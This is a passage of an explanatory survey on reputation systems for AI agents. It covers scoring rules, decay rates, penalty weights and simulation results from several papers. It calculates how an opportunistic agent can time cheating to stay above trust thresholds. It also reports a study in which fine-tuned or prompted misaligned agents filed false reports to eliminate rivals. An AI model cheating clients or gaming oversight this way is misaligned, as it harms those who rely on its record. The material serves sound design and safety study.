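# Reputation systems for AI agents: decay rates, reputation weights and falling average reputation

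## How a reputation system scores an agent

A reputation system collects judgements of how the members of a community have behaved, combines them into a score for each member, and shows the score to anyone deciding whether to deal with that member. Online auction sites ran the first widely used ones. Buyers and sellers there were strangers, and one side had to send money or goods first. A public record of past dealings gave both some reason to take the risk. The members of the community can also be AI agents, which are programs, today usually built on large language models, that carry out tasks with some independence, such as writing code, buying services or negotiating with other programs. Anyone who hires or trades with such an agent is also dealing with a stranger.

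Other safeguards address the problem poorly. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) observes that in online trade it is often unclear which jurisdiction applies, and that legal action can cost more than the contract is worth. Conventional computer security protects the owner of a resource against intruders, but the user of an online service often needs protection against the provider. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) takes this reversal as the starting point for the whole subject. A reputation system relies on social pressure, since members report on each other and a bad report harms the offender.

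### The rating loop

Suppose a client hires an agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent delivers a patch, and it passes the client's tests. The client then rates that interaction, in the simplest case with 1 for good or 0 for bad. A central register adds the rating to the agent's record and computes a new reputation score. The next client looks up the score before choosing whom to hire, so an agent or operator that plans ahead will consider that client while the agent is still writing the patch.

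Schlosser, Voss and Brückner (2006), in *On the Simulation of Global Reputation Systems*, name the parts of a reputation system. A rater judges a ratee, a collector gathers the ratings, a processor combines them, and an emitter publishes the result. The paper calls the processor's formula the metric, and most of the design literature is about it. Designers also have to decide where ratings are kept. Ratings can go to one central register, or each participant can keep its own and answer enquiries from others, in which case two enquirers may get different scores for the same agent. The rules below all produce a single score that everyone sees, which is simpler to analyse.

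Jøsang and Ismail weight each rating by the rater's own record, because raters differ in credibility. Under their formula, a good rating counts almost in full from a rater with a thousand good ratings, as half a rating from one with three good ratings and no bad ones, and for nothing from one with no record (own calculation). They also allow a rating to carry more weight when more money was at stake. eBay's original feedback score lacked this adjustment, so sellers could build a high reputation by selling cheap goods, as Schlosser and colleagues note.

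The last step of the loop is using the score. People may prefer high scorers as partners, or pay them more. An operator can also build consequences into the system. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a policy engine, software that reads an agent's record and decides which tasks the agent may take, which data and tools it may use, how thoroughly others will check its work, and how much collateral it must deposit. Without such consequences, an agent loses nothing by letting its score fall.

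AI agents encounter reputation systems today mainly in markets for software work. Chishti and colleagues describe marketplaces where agents bid for debugging, patching and security audits, often with no central operator to vouch for them. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would give such markets a shared place to record agents' identities and the feedback on them. Another setting is open publishing, where generative models have made plausible text nearly free to produce and readers don't have enough attention for it all. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) designs a network that ranks authors by track record. Prost tests this design on synthetic data, Chishti and colleagues illustrate theirs with an invented scenario, and neither paper reports results from a working market.

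### Two jobs for one number

A score can reveal what an agent is like, including how able it is, how often it makes mistakes and whether someone built it to cheat. Economists call this hidden information when one side of a deal knows it and the other does not. A score can also give an agent a reason to behave well when it is able to do the work but would gain by skimping on it, and the client cannot watch. This problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard.

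The two jobs are easier to tell apart in models that contain only one of them. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) state the assumption behind the beta rule described below, which is that each party has a fixed probability of giving a successful interaction. The score estimates that probability. Such an agent makes no choices, so a designer has no behavior to encourage. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* covers the opposite case. Everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities, so buyers have nothing to learn about them. Sellers choose between two levels of effort, one of which is worthless to the buyer, and the mechanism succeeds to the extent that it induces high effort.

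The best way to score an agent depends on whether its quality is fixed or it chooses how to behave in each round. If its quality is fixed, a rating from last year is as informative as one from yesterday, so discarding it wastes evidence. If the agent chooses afresh each round, old ratings matter less than how the next rating will affect what it earns. Schlosser and colleagues simulated many scoring rules against several kinds of hostile agent. A rule that used only the latest rating was the only established one to hold up against agents that behaved well until others trusted them and then behaved badly, though it is a very crude way to estimate a fixed quality. It also broke down once about half the agents were issuing false bad ratings, while the beta rule lasted to about 70 per cent. A plain average of all ratings was useless in these runs because even honest agents drifted to a neutral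 score. Schlosser and colleagues suggest that false bad ratings may have weighed too heavily. All the simulated agents followed fixed scripts, so the ranking of the rules may not hold for an agent that studies the rule and adapts.

Chishti and colleagues expect AI agents to pose both problems at once. An agent's competence varies across kinds of task, and an agent may learn to pass the check without doing the work.

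### Four scoring rules

Write s for the latest rating, 1 or 0. The plain average is the sum of all n ratings divided by their number:

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

R is the reputation score, here between 0 and 1. Jøsang lists Amazon and the review site Epinions among the sites that used an average. In an average of n ratings, each rating has the same weight, 1/n, so each new rating has less influence as the record grows. After 100 ratings, one more moves the score by less than 0.01. An average is fine for estimating a fixed quality, but it is a weak incentive because an agent with a long record can misbehave for some time before its score changes much.

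The accumulated sum adds ratings up:

S′ = δS + s

S is the old total, S′ is the new one, and δ, the retention factor, is the share of the old total kept each round. With δ = 1, S is a running total. eBay used a total of this kind, with ratings of +1, 0 and −1. Jøsang says anyone can understand such a total but considers it a poor picture of a participant. One reason, according to Schlosser and colleagues, is that an agent can cheat in a small enough fraction of its dealings and still increase its total. eBay later displayed the percentage of positive ratings as well.

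A running total also has no natural scale. To compare rules in their simulation, Schlosser and colleagues had to set the score at which others would trust an agent completely under each rule: 120 for the eBay-style total, 2,000 for a total weighted by transaction value, and 1 for the average. If δ is below 1, the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

The moving average replaces part of the old score with the latest rating:

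R′ = (1 − λ)R + λs

The decay rate λ is the share of the score replaced in each round, so older ratings fade faster when λ is higher. A rating that is t rounds old has weight λ(1 − λ)ᵗ. With λ = 0.1, the latest rating has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081; the weight halves in between six and seven rounds. The score stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there, and the register has to store only one number per agent. If δ = 1 − λ, the moving average R equals λ times the fading sum S, plus whatever remains of the starting score. One unit of S therefore corresponds to only λ units of R, so payoffs per unit are not directly comparable between the two rules.

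The beta reputation rule, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced, counts good and bad ratings separately. With a good ratings and b bad ones the score is

R = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

The 1 and the 2 come from prior counts, because the rule starts every agent with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, and a single good rating raises its score to 0.67, where the plain average would be 1. The rule is named after the beta distribution, a family of curves that show how likely each possible value of an unknown probability is, given the counts so far. The score is the mean of the curve for the agent's counts. In the worked example in *The Beta Reputation System*, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 0.8.

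Jøsang later generalized the prior so that a designer can choose its weight, C, and a base rate, which is the score expected before any evidence. Setting C to 2 and the base rate to one half gives the original rule. A larger C makes the score respond more slowly to new ratings. The base rate lets an operator start newcomers above or below the middle, which affects agents that drop a bad name and come back under a new one.

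A system can make old ratings fade by multiplying both counts by a retention factor δ before adding each new rating: a′ = δa + s and b′ = δb + (1 − s). Jøsang and Ismail, Schlosser and colleagues, and Jøsang in 2007 all write λ for the share kept, which is the reverse of λ in the moving average above. Schlosser and colleagues simulated the beta rule with λ = 0.99, so old ratings faded very slowly.

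The table shows one agent's scores over eight rounds. The agent earns good ratings in every round except round 6. The sum starts at 0 with δ = 0.9, the moving average starts at 0.5 with λ = 0.1, and the beta rule has no fading (own calculation).

| Round | Rating | Plain average | Accumulated sum | Moving average | Beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
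| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.44 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.10 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 3.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 4.32 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 4.89 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The same conduct ends with a score of 0.88, 0.70 or 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the rule, so interpreting a threshold such as "hire only above 0.75" requires knowing which rule produced the score. The moving average is lowest because it still includes 43 per cent of the starting value of 0.5 after eight rounds. It also depends on the order of the ratings, and would end at 0.74 if the bad rating came in round 1 and at 0.68 if it came in round 8. The plain average and the beta score would not change. None of the four rules, as written here, treats a bad rating more severely than a good one, so designers who want harsher or escalating penalties must add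 them.

These are the simplest types. Prost's review lists others, including flow models such as EigenTrust, which computes everyone's score at once by passing trust from rater to rater through the network. Flow models mostly help decide whose ratings to believe.

### How much evidence stands behind a score

An agent with one good rating out of two and an agent with 100 out of 200 both have a plain average of 0.5. The second record makes it fairly certain that the agent succeeds about half the time, but the first is compatible with almost any success rate.

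The beta rule also provides a measure of uncertainty, because the curve behind the score narrows as ratings come in. If m is the score and N the number of ratings, the variance of the curve is m(1 − m)/(N + 3). The square root of this, the standard deviation, is a rough measure of how far off the score may be. Seven good ratings and one bad one give a score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Seventy-nine good and nineteen bad also give 0.80, but with a standard deviation of 0.04 (own calculation). A client who could lose a lot from one failure has reason to prefer the second agent.

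Fading limits how much evidence can build up. With δ = 0.9, the two counts together can never exceed 10, so the uncertainty eventually stops shrinking, however long the agent has been active. This is appropriate if agents change, because a long record is weak evidence about an agent that has since received a new underlying model. Jøsang and Ismail show that faster forgetting also lowers the highest score a spotless record can reach. That maximum is 0.92 with δ = 0.9, and 0.67 when only the last rating counts (own calculation, converted from their scale of −1 to 1). An operator who requires 0.95 for access would lock out every agent under either setting.

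Chishti and colleagues describe a case in which the uncertainty in a score changes the decision. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, and agent β has completed 50 with 88 per cent. The beta rule gives them scores of 0.92 and 0.87. The standard deviation of β's score is close to 0.05, about as large as the gap, so the records do not establish that α is the better debugger (own calculation). The job in the scenario, however, is a security audit of a contract that handles 10 million dollars. α has completed ten security audits, which automated scanners checked, and β has completed thirty, of which human experts judged 85 per cent successful.

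The proposal therefore keeps a separate record for each kind of work and stores with every outcome how rigorous the check was. When there is little evidence for a job, the policy engine can reject the agent or ask for a larger deposit. According to the proposal, there is no settled way yet to measure how rigorous a check is. A designer who cannot wait for one can at least publish the number of ratings next to the score, which takes little work and prevents the worst misreadings.

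### A running example

Suppose an agent acts once per round and can be honest or dishonest each time. Its reputation follows the moving average.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | rating of the latest act | 1 if honest, 0 if dishonest |
| λ | decay rate: share of the old score replaced in each round | 0.1 |
| g | gain from dishonesty: extra payoff in the round when the agent cheats | 0.3 |
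| w | reputation weight: payoff per round for each unit of reputation score | left open |
| β | discount factor: value of a payoff one round later, relative to the same payoff now | 0.9 |

In each round, the agent's payoff is w times its score at the start of the round, plus 0.3 if it cheats. The rating for its action in that round changes its score, and so its payoff, from the next round on.

Discounting makes later payoffs count for less. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, one unit of payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and one unit two rounds ahead is worth 0.81. One unit in every round forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The factor can represent impatience, or a 10 per cent chance after each round that the agent's business ends.

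If the agent acted only once, it would gain 0.3 more by cheating. In a repeated game, the parties face the same kind of choice again and again and can respond to what happened before, so the agent also has to consider how cheating would affect later rounds. Jøsang and Ismail call this the "shadow of the future", a phrase they borrow from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The partners can change from round to round, as long as the next one can see the agent's record.

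An agent that cheats enters the next round with 0.1 less reputation than if it had stayed honest, whatever its current score. If it is honest from then on, the shortfall shrinks to 0.09 in the round after, then to 0.081, and so on. Cheating therefore gains the agent 0.3 at once but reduces its later payoffs by 0.1w, 0.09w, 0.081w and so on, each discounted to the present (own calculation). The agent does better by cheating only if w is small enough. The calculation assumes that there is always a next round. An agent that knows which round is its last has no future payoffs to lose, so its score doesn't deter it from cheating in that round.

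The examples so far assume that every rating is correct. More realistically, ratings are noisy, which economists call imperfect monitoring. Honest conduct sometimes earns a bad rating and dishonest conduct a good one. Chishti and colleagues expect this even without bad faith, because expert reviewers disagree and automated tools raise false alarms. Suppose that one honest act in ten gets a 0 and one dishonest act in five gets a 1. An agent that is always honest then scores around 0.9, and one that always cheats scores around 0.2. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 if ratings were correct, and the reward for honesty shrinks in the same proportion (own calculation). An honest agent can also get a low score through bad luck, and this happens more often when the score effectively rests on fewer ratings. That limits how fast a system can discount old ratings.

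## Choosing how fast old conduct is forgotten

The decay rate λ determines how many ratings effectively count toward a score. A low λ smooths out mistaken ratings but makes the score slow to reflect a change in conduct, and a high λ does the reverse. Choosing λ is a strategic problem as well as a statistical one, because an agent that knows the decay rule can time its bad conduct around it.

### Noise and delay

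The half-life of a rating is the number of rounds after which it has half its original weight. Each round multiplies the weight by 1 − λ, so the half-life h solves (1 − λ)ʰ = 0.5, which gives

h = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − λ)

The effective number of ratings is the size of the plain average that would be as noisy as the moving average. Suppose the ratings are independent and each has variance v. A plain average of n ratings has variance v/n. The moving average has variance v times the sum of its squared weights. The weights are λ, λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)² and so on, and their squares add up to λ²/(1 − (1 − λ)²), or λ/(2 − λ). Setting this equal to 1/n gives

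n = (2 − λ)/λ

The table applies both formulas. The noise column shows the standard deviation of an honest agent's score when one honest act in ten gets a bad rating. The last column shows how many bad acts in a row, all correctly rated, lower a perfect score to below 0.7 (own calculation).

| Decay rate λ | Half-life in rounds | Effective number of ratings | Noise in an honest agent's score | Bad acts until the score is below 0.7 |
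|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 199 | 0.02 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 19 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 | 1 |

The 19 in the table is consistent with the limit of 10 on the beta rule's counts under the same fading, because the 19 measures noise and the 10 is a total of weights.

Suppose clients hire only agents with a score of 0.7 or more. An honest agent that receives one mistaken rating in ten has an average score of 0.9, but its score still falls below 0.7 in about 12 per cent of rounds with λ = 0.5, about 1 per cent with λ = 0.1, and practically never with λ = 0.01. In a market of 1,000 such agents, all still collecting ratings, mistaken ratings alone would put about 120 below the threshold at any moment with λ = 0.5 and about 10 with λ = 0.1 (own calculation).

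Slow decay harms clients when an agent turns dishonest. At λ = 0.01, an agent with a perfect score can cheat 36 clients before its score falls below 0.7. Mistaken ratings hardly alter this delay, because the agent starts closer to 0.7 but its score falls more slowly. If one dishonest act in five gets a good rating, the average score falls from 0.9 towards 0.2 and crosses 0.7 after 34, 4 and 1 bad acts at the three decay rates (own calculation).

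Thirty-six acts span about five weeks for an agent that does one job a day, but less than nine hours for an agent that does a hundred. A designer therefore also has to choose whether old ratings fade with each new rating or with elapsed time. If they fade with each new rating, a busy agent can make a bad one count for little by doing a few hours of easy work. Fading with elapsed time means that a busy agent's score is based on far more evidence than a quiet agent's, so the same score is more reliable for the busy agent.

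Some changes to an agent are visible from outside, such as when its operator announces that it has replaced the underlying model. The register can then discount the older ratings, which is better than keeping λ constantly high to catch an event that happens twice a year.

### Build-and-exploit cycles

A perfect score survives k bad acts in a row as long as (1 − λ)ᵏ is at least 0.7. At λ = 0.1, the score falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 after three bad acts, so the agent can still find a fourth client to cheat before the score drops to 0.656. A perfect score survives 35 bad acts at λ = 0.01, one at λ = 0.3 and none above 0.3. Even above 0.3, the agent can cheat one client before its score falls below 0.7 (own calculation).

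An agent can also spread its cheating out so that it never falls below the line. There is a ceiling on how often it can do this. In each round the score changes by λ(s − R), where s is the new rating and R the old score. Adding these changes over T rounds gives

average rating = average score + (final score − first score)/(λT)

The last term approaches zero as T grows, because the score cannot change by more than 1 in total, so in the long run the average rating equals the average score. If the score is always at least 0.7, at least 70 per cent of the ratings are good, so with correct ratings the agent is dishonest at most 30 per cent of the time. This limit is the same for every λ. An agent that starts with a perfect score can exceed it by at most 0.3/λ bad acts in total, which is 3 at λ = 0.1 and 30 at λ = 0.01.

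Faster decay keeps agents further below the ceiling on dishonesty, because each bad act lowers the score more. An agent that cheats whenever its score would stay at 0.7 or above settles at nearly 30 per cent dishonesty with λ = 0.01, 25 per cent with λ = 0.1, and 20 per cent with λ = 0.2. With λ above 0.3, any cheating would take its score below 0.7 (own calculation).

This suggests that designers should choose a high λ, and the simulations by Schlosser and colleagues suggested the same. The case for a high λ is weaker if the agent is willing to drop below the line and climb back. Suppose some clients with small jobs never check scores. The agent cheats every client who does check, then does small jobs honestly for those who don't until its score is back at 0.7. In this build-and-exploit cycle, about 30 per cent of the agent's acts are dishonest with λ = 0.01, a third with λ = 0.1 and 40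 per cent with λ = 0.5 (own calculation). In all three cases, every client who relied on the score gets cheated. Fast decay shortens each run of cheating, but it also means the agent needs fewer honest jobs to rebuild its score.

So no value of λ stops the cycle by itself. An operator can make rebuilding harder by giving small jobs little weight in the score, or by making the score rise more slowly than it falls. The operator can also tie the agent's earnings more closely to its score. With faster decay, the loss from a bad rating comes sooner, so a smaller reputation weight is enough to deter an agent that discounts the future.

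### What theory says about short and long records

The clients in these calculations apply a fixed cutoff and don't consider why a record looks the way it does. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models clients who do. In market terms, one long-lived agent serves a new client in every round. Each client deals with the agent once and sees only its conduct in the last few rounds, recorded without errors. The agent may be an opportunist.

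A client who sees from the record that an agent cheated recently knows the agent is an opportunist. The client may trust it anyway, because the agent has a reason to behave well until the record no longer shows the cheating. Trust therefore grows gradually as the record clears. The clients who benefit during this time know what kind of agent they are dealing with, and the loss falls on a later client who sees only good conduct. Liu and Skrzypacz call this build-up of trust a reputation bubble.

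The result depends on what clients believe about the agent as well as on the length of the record. An earlier working paper by Liu and Skrzypacz, *Limited Records and Reputation*, compares games where clients know what type of player they face with games where they are unsure. When records are limited, the two kinds of game have very different equilibria.

If clients see only the last ten rounds, an opportunist can cheat and then wait for the bad rating to drop off its record. With a moving average, the rating fades gradually. At λ = 0.1, it keeps 35 per cent of its original weight after ten rounds and 12 per cent after twenty (own calculation). The average also hides the order of events, so a client who sees a score of 0.75 cannot tell whether an agent is recovering or has just begun to cheat. This makes it harder for clients to ride a bubble knowingly, but it also deprives careful clients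 of a warning.

A short record can still give a seller an incentive to behave well. This happens in some models where a patient seller, who might be committed to honest conduct, meets a new, short-sighted client in each round. The incentive fails, however, when clients who see only a short record can also see what other clients choose. Marketplaces that show how many customers an agent has had provide nearly the same information.

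Long records have a different weakness in models where ability is uncertain. Hörner and Lambert (2020), in *Motivational Ratings*, ask how a rating should weight the past to maximise a worker's effort. Nobody, including the worker, knows the worker's ability exactly. Output is the sum of ability, hidden effort and random noise. Employers pay in advance for the output they expect, so a worker gains from effort only by making employers think better of its ability. The rater sees all output and commits to a rating rule. All the random terms are normally distributed, and the paper considers only equilibria in which effort depends on the date and not on past results.

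In the simplest version, ability never changes, and employers see every output and weight them all equally. After t outputs, each has a weight of 1/(t + 1/Σ) in the employers' estimate, where Σ is the initial uncertainty about ability relative to the noise in one output. By the hundredth round, extra effort hardly moves the estimate, so the worker has little reason to make any. The plain average has the same weakness, which remains here even though employers draw correct conclusions from the record.

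Hörner and Lambert prove that the rating that produces the most effort is a weighted sum of past outputs, and that in the steady state it has two parts. One fades at the rate best suited to estimating ability, which is faster when ability changes a lot relative to the noise. The other fades at the worker's discount rate. The rating can be more persistent than accuracy alone would require if the worker is patient and cares about distant ratings, but it must react quickly to motivate an impatient worker.

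In the paper's three-round example, the rating before the last round combines the outputs of rounds 1 and 2. With Σ = 1, uncertainty about ability equals the noise in one output. The best weights are then 0.46 on the older output and 0.54 on the newer one for a worker with a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.27 and 0.73 for a worker with a discount factor of 0.5 (own calculation from the paper's formula). If ability is uncertain enough, the older output gets a negative weight, so past good work lowers the worker's rating. This is because the older output mostly reveals ability, and subtracting it leaves a rating that reflects more of the recent effort. With a discount factor of 0.9, this requires Σ above 19, so a negative weight is unlikely to be needed in the running example.

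The ratings that Hörner and Lambert consider include both moving windows and moving averages, but a single λ cannot reproduce a sum of two different rates. Deployed systems have moved some way towards using two speeds. According to *Pricing for the Stars*, Amazon has put disproportionate emphasis on recent reviews since 2015, and the games platform Steam has shown a recent average next to the overall one since 2016. But showing two scores separately differs from adding them, because clients can compare the two and separate lasting ability from recent effort, whereas in the model blending old and new evidence is part of what keeps the worker trying.

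An operator of an agent market can apply the finding that the best weights depend on the rated agent's patience, but should be careful about adopting the exact weights. Hörner and Lambert say that their analysis doesn't apply to ratings meant to match customers with products, and a score for AI agents usually also has to match customers with agents. Their model also assumes normally distributed output, which ratings of 0 and 1 are far from. Still, an agent that its operator plans to run for a week needs a score that reacts within days, because later consequences will not reach it.

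### Agents that stop working

An agent without jobs gets no ratings, so its moving average stays the same. A score of 0.9 from last year may therefore describe an agent that has since changed completely. And if every client applies the 0.7 threshold, an honest agent that falls below it through bad luck is stuck there, because nobody will hire it.

The three main options are to fade the score towards zero, pull it towards a starting value, or leave it alone and reduce only the amount of evidence behind it. The table shows the effect of ten idle rounds on a good and a bad score under each option, at a rate of λ = 0.1 per round and with a starting value of 0.5 (own calculation).

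| Treatment of idle agents | Score of 0.9 becomes | Score of 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fade the score | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Pull it towards 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Fade only the evidence | 0.90 | 0.20 |

*Towards dynamic interaction-based reputation models* (Melnikov, Mazzara and colleagues, 2018) multiplies a user's score by a forgetting factor for each period without activity and adds points for the next interaction. The paper compares the resulting rankings of 15,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, with the site's own. Ranking users by the sum of their past scores matched the site's ranking better than ranking them by their current score. Stack Overflow's reputation is a running total, so the comparison favoured a measure that keeps the past. Letting a score decay towards zero makes sense if zero means no recent activity, but on the 0-to-1 scale used here zero means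 constant cheating, so an honest agent that took a break would look like a cheat. In the running example, three idle rounds would take a score of 0.9 below the hiring line.

Pulling the score towards a starting value treats old evidence as uninformative, which is more accurate, but it also raises bad scores without the agent doing any work. With a starting value of 0.75, an agent at 0.2 would be back above the 0.7 line after 23 idle rounds (own calculation), while with a starting value of 0.5 a bad agent never gets back to the line by waiting. The starting value therefore has to be below the line, but then newcomers also start below it and need some other way to get their first jobs. Under both rules, average scores can fall across a market just because some agents have little work.

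### Fading only the evidence

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a shared knowledge base in which AI agents submit entries and vote on which to accept. Agents with better records have more voting weight. Each agent has a beta score, and both of its counts shrink by 1 per cent per round. Their ratio doesn't change while the agent is inactive, so the score stays the same but its uncertainty grows. A client or policy engine must therefore check the uncertainty too, because the score alone doesn't show that the record is old.

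As a side effect, the formula shrinks the starting counts along with the real ones, so after a long break the counts are too small to keep the score steady. For example, an agent with counts of 90 and 10 has a score of 0.9. After 500 idle rounds, one bad outcome would lower the score to 0.36, and one good outcome would raise it to 0.96 (own calculation). A rule that fades the counts towards the starting counts avoids such jumps, but it moves the score towards 0.5.

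Johnson tested the proposal in a simulation with 100 scripted agents over 500 rounds, and ran each configuration 30 times. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the agents followed the build-and-exploit pattern, and others were lazy, faulty or malicious. The measure of success was the share of accepted entries that were good. With 40 per cent honest agents, the full protocol reached 0.826, against 0.791 for a simple majority vote. With 25 per cent honest agents, the figures were 0.807 and 0.740. Removing reputation weights lowered the full protocol's result by 3.2 and 6.9 percentage points respectively, so the scores helped, and they helped more when there were more bad agents.

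None of this supports the chosen decay rate. Johnson switched off several parts of the protocol in turn, but not decay, and leaves a sensitivity test to future work. A rate of 1 per cent gives a half-life of 69 rounds, which is long enough for a sudden change of conduct to go unnoticed for a while. None of the four reported measures tracks the build-and-exploit agents separately. Johnson warns that decay can also be too aggressive, in which case honest agents lose influence whenever they take part less often, while malicious agents can stay influential by being very active.

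### A scorer with a three-day half-life

In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) chose much faster forgetting. They built Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn also uses the beta rule. Both counts move back towards their starting value of 1 as time passes, with a half-life of three days, even when no new ratings arrive.

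Cairn then moves the score towards 0.5 when evidence is thin. If N is the weight of the ratings that remain after fading, confidence is c = N/(N + 3), and the published score is

R = cm + (1 − c)/2

where m is the mean of the beta curve. An unrated agent gets 0.5 with a confidence of 0, which distinguishes it from an agent with a mixed record. One completely negative rating moves it only to 0.458. When a user asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out anything with a confidence below 0.3.

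Fast fading and this caution together make the score depend on how often an agent is rated. An agent with a perfect record and one full-weight rating a day never scores above 0.72, while ten a day would raise its score to 0.95. If the agent rated once a day stops working, it disappears from the recommendations after about six days (own calculation). A hiring threshold of 0.7 in such a system excludes many good agents that are rarely rated, so a designer would have to base the threshold on the expected number of ratings.

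In simulations by Chard and colleagues, averaged over 100 runs, agents that answered correctly at first and then turned bad were caught in 95 per cent of cases within the simulated period, and the rest were caught in longer runs. The outcome after that depended on how agents chose partners. When they picked partners with probability proportional to the score, a caught agent received few requests, its bad ratings faded, and it came back into use. It then failed again and was exposed by new ratings. This repeats the exploit cycle, except that the agent only had to wait instead of rebuilding its reputation.

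Chard and colleagues also compared ways of choosing partners by how well the reputation scores identified liars, meaning agents that always gave wrong answers. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that are right and has a maximum of 1. Random choice reached 1.00, and choice in proportion to reputation score reached 0.94. A hard filter, which allowed only partners with a reputation score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, reached 0.07. Agents that failed the filter got no requests and so no new ratings, and the old evidence about them faded. The low figure exaggerates the harm, because a liar that gets no requests can't mislead anyone. Still, a strict filter works poorly with fast decay, and someone has to keep sending test jobs to the agents it excludes.

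Changing the decay rate does not help when most of the incoming ratings are false. In the simulations, Cairn held up against agents that rated every peer 0 as long as these agents were a minority. As they approached half the population, nearly all honest agents were flagged.

Cairn computes how far a score has faded each time someone reads it, but saves the result only when a new rating arrives. An idle agent's score therefore drifts smoothly towards 0.5 when read live, while a stored copy stays the same for days and then changes suddenly when the next rating comes in. People monitoring the system can mistake this change for a reaction to the new rating, even if that rating was good. Chard and colleagues advise users to treat every score as a timestamped observation and to read it again before acting.

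Chard and colleagues do not report comparing the three-day half-life with other values, so neither of these 2026 systems offers evidence for a particular rate. Cairn does keep every rating in a permanent log, so its history can be rescored under other rules. With such a log, an operator can try several half-lives and count how often good agents would have fallen below the threshold and how long known failures would have stayed above it. This replay measures only noise and delay, because agents that learn the new half-life may behave differently from those in the log. Measuring that change requires a live trial or a simulation with agents that adapt.

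## Choosing how hard to penalise bad conduct

The beta reputation rule gives a bad act the same weight as a good one, so an agent can offset each bad act with a known number of good ones. A designer can increase that number by counting every bad act several times, or by giving each bad act more weight than the one before. Harsher penalties also lower the reputations of honest agents that make mistakes, so the designer has to know how often such mistakes happen.

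### Three prices for a false report

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) compare these designs in communities where AI agents police each other. An agent can report another for breaking the rules, and its score measures how reliable its reports have been. Each report adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total. When the total reaches 0.67, a small language model checks the case, and the system removes the target if the check confirms a violation. New agents start with a score of 0.67, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. An agent with a lower score needs support from other reporters.

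Write v for an agent's valid reports and f for its false ones. All three rules start from prior counts of 2 good and 1 bad:

- equal weights: R = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)
- k times: R = (2 + v) / (3 + v + kf)
- escalating: R = (2 + v) / (3 + v + kf(f + 1)/2)

Under the escalating rule, the first false report counts k times, the second 2k times and the third 3k times, so f false reports count kf(f + 1)/2 times in total.

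Suppose a fixed share p of an agent's reports is false. As reports accumulate, its score approaches 1 − p under equal weights and (1 − p)/(1 + (k − 1)p) under the k-times rule. Under the escalating rule, the score approaches 0 for any p above 0, because the total penalty grows with the square of the number of reports while the total credit grows linearly.

When good and bad conduct carry equal weight, an agent can easily mix true and false reports. An agent that files two true reports and then a false one has a score of 4/6, or 0.67, and it returns to that score each time it repeats the pattern. It can therefore lie in a third of its reports indefinitely and still trigger a check on its own. Each check costs the platform money and adds to the risk that the small model will remove an innocent competitor by mistake.

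With k = 3, an agent needs six true reports for each lie to stay at the threshold of 0.67. A reporter that lies half the time settles at 0.25, far below the threshold, because each false report counts as three against each true one. The k-times rule is weaker against agents that lie less often, since one that lies in fewer than one report in seven can stay above 0.67 indefinitely. The escalating rule closes this gap, but honest agents that sometimes make mistakes can file false reports at the same low rates.

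The table uses k = 3. We calculated the last two columns by applying Ye and Steinhardt's formulas to an agent that must never fall below 0.67.

| Rule | Long-run score if half the reports are false | True reports needed to offset 10 false ones | Most false reports possible in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 20 | 333 |
| Three times | 0.25 | 60 | 142 |
| Escalating | 0 | 330 | 17 |

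### The experiment

Ye and Steinhardt simulated three environments. In the first, agents advertised products on social media and competed for users' votes. In the second, chatbot services answered the same requests and competed for users' preference. In the third, agents fished from a shared lake whose stock could collapse. The first two had 16, 32 or 64 agents, and the lake had 4 to 20. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and the results are averages over eight random seeds.

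Half the agents in each run were misaligned, in one of four ways. Some were versions of the model Qwen3-Next-80B fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the environments. The others received a prompt to win at all costs, the same prompt with a hint to use the reporting system against competitors, or an explicit instruction to do so. Three environments and four kinds of misaligned agent give twelve settings.

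The fine-tuned agents filed many false reports in the advertising and chatbot environments, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that reporting a rival would reduce competition. In the lake environment, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because an agent that overfishes harms every other agent, including misaligned ones.

The paper tests five mechanisms:

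- Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
- Checked has the small model verify each report first.
- Backfire also removes the reporter if the check rejects its report.
- RepVote uses the equal-weight score.
- EscRepVote uses the escalating score with k = 3.

Ye and Steinhardt measure accuracy by plotting the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of compliant agents removed, round by round. They divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. They used a larger model, GPT-5 mini, to identify the rule-breakers afterwards.

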